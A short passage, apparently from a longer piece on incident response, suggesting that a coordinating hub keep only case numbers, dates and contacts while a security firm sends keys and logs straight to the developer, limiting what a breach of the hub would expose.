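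The hub also doesn't need to hold the evidence. It could keep only case numbers, dates and contact details, while the security firm sends the keys and logs directly to the developer. A thief who broke into the hub would then find a list of investigations, which could still do harm, but no working keys or patients' records.
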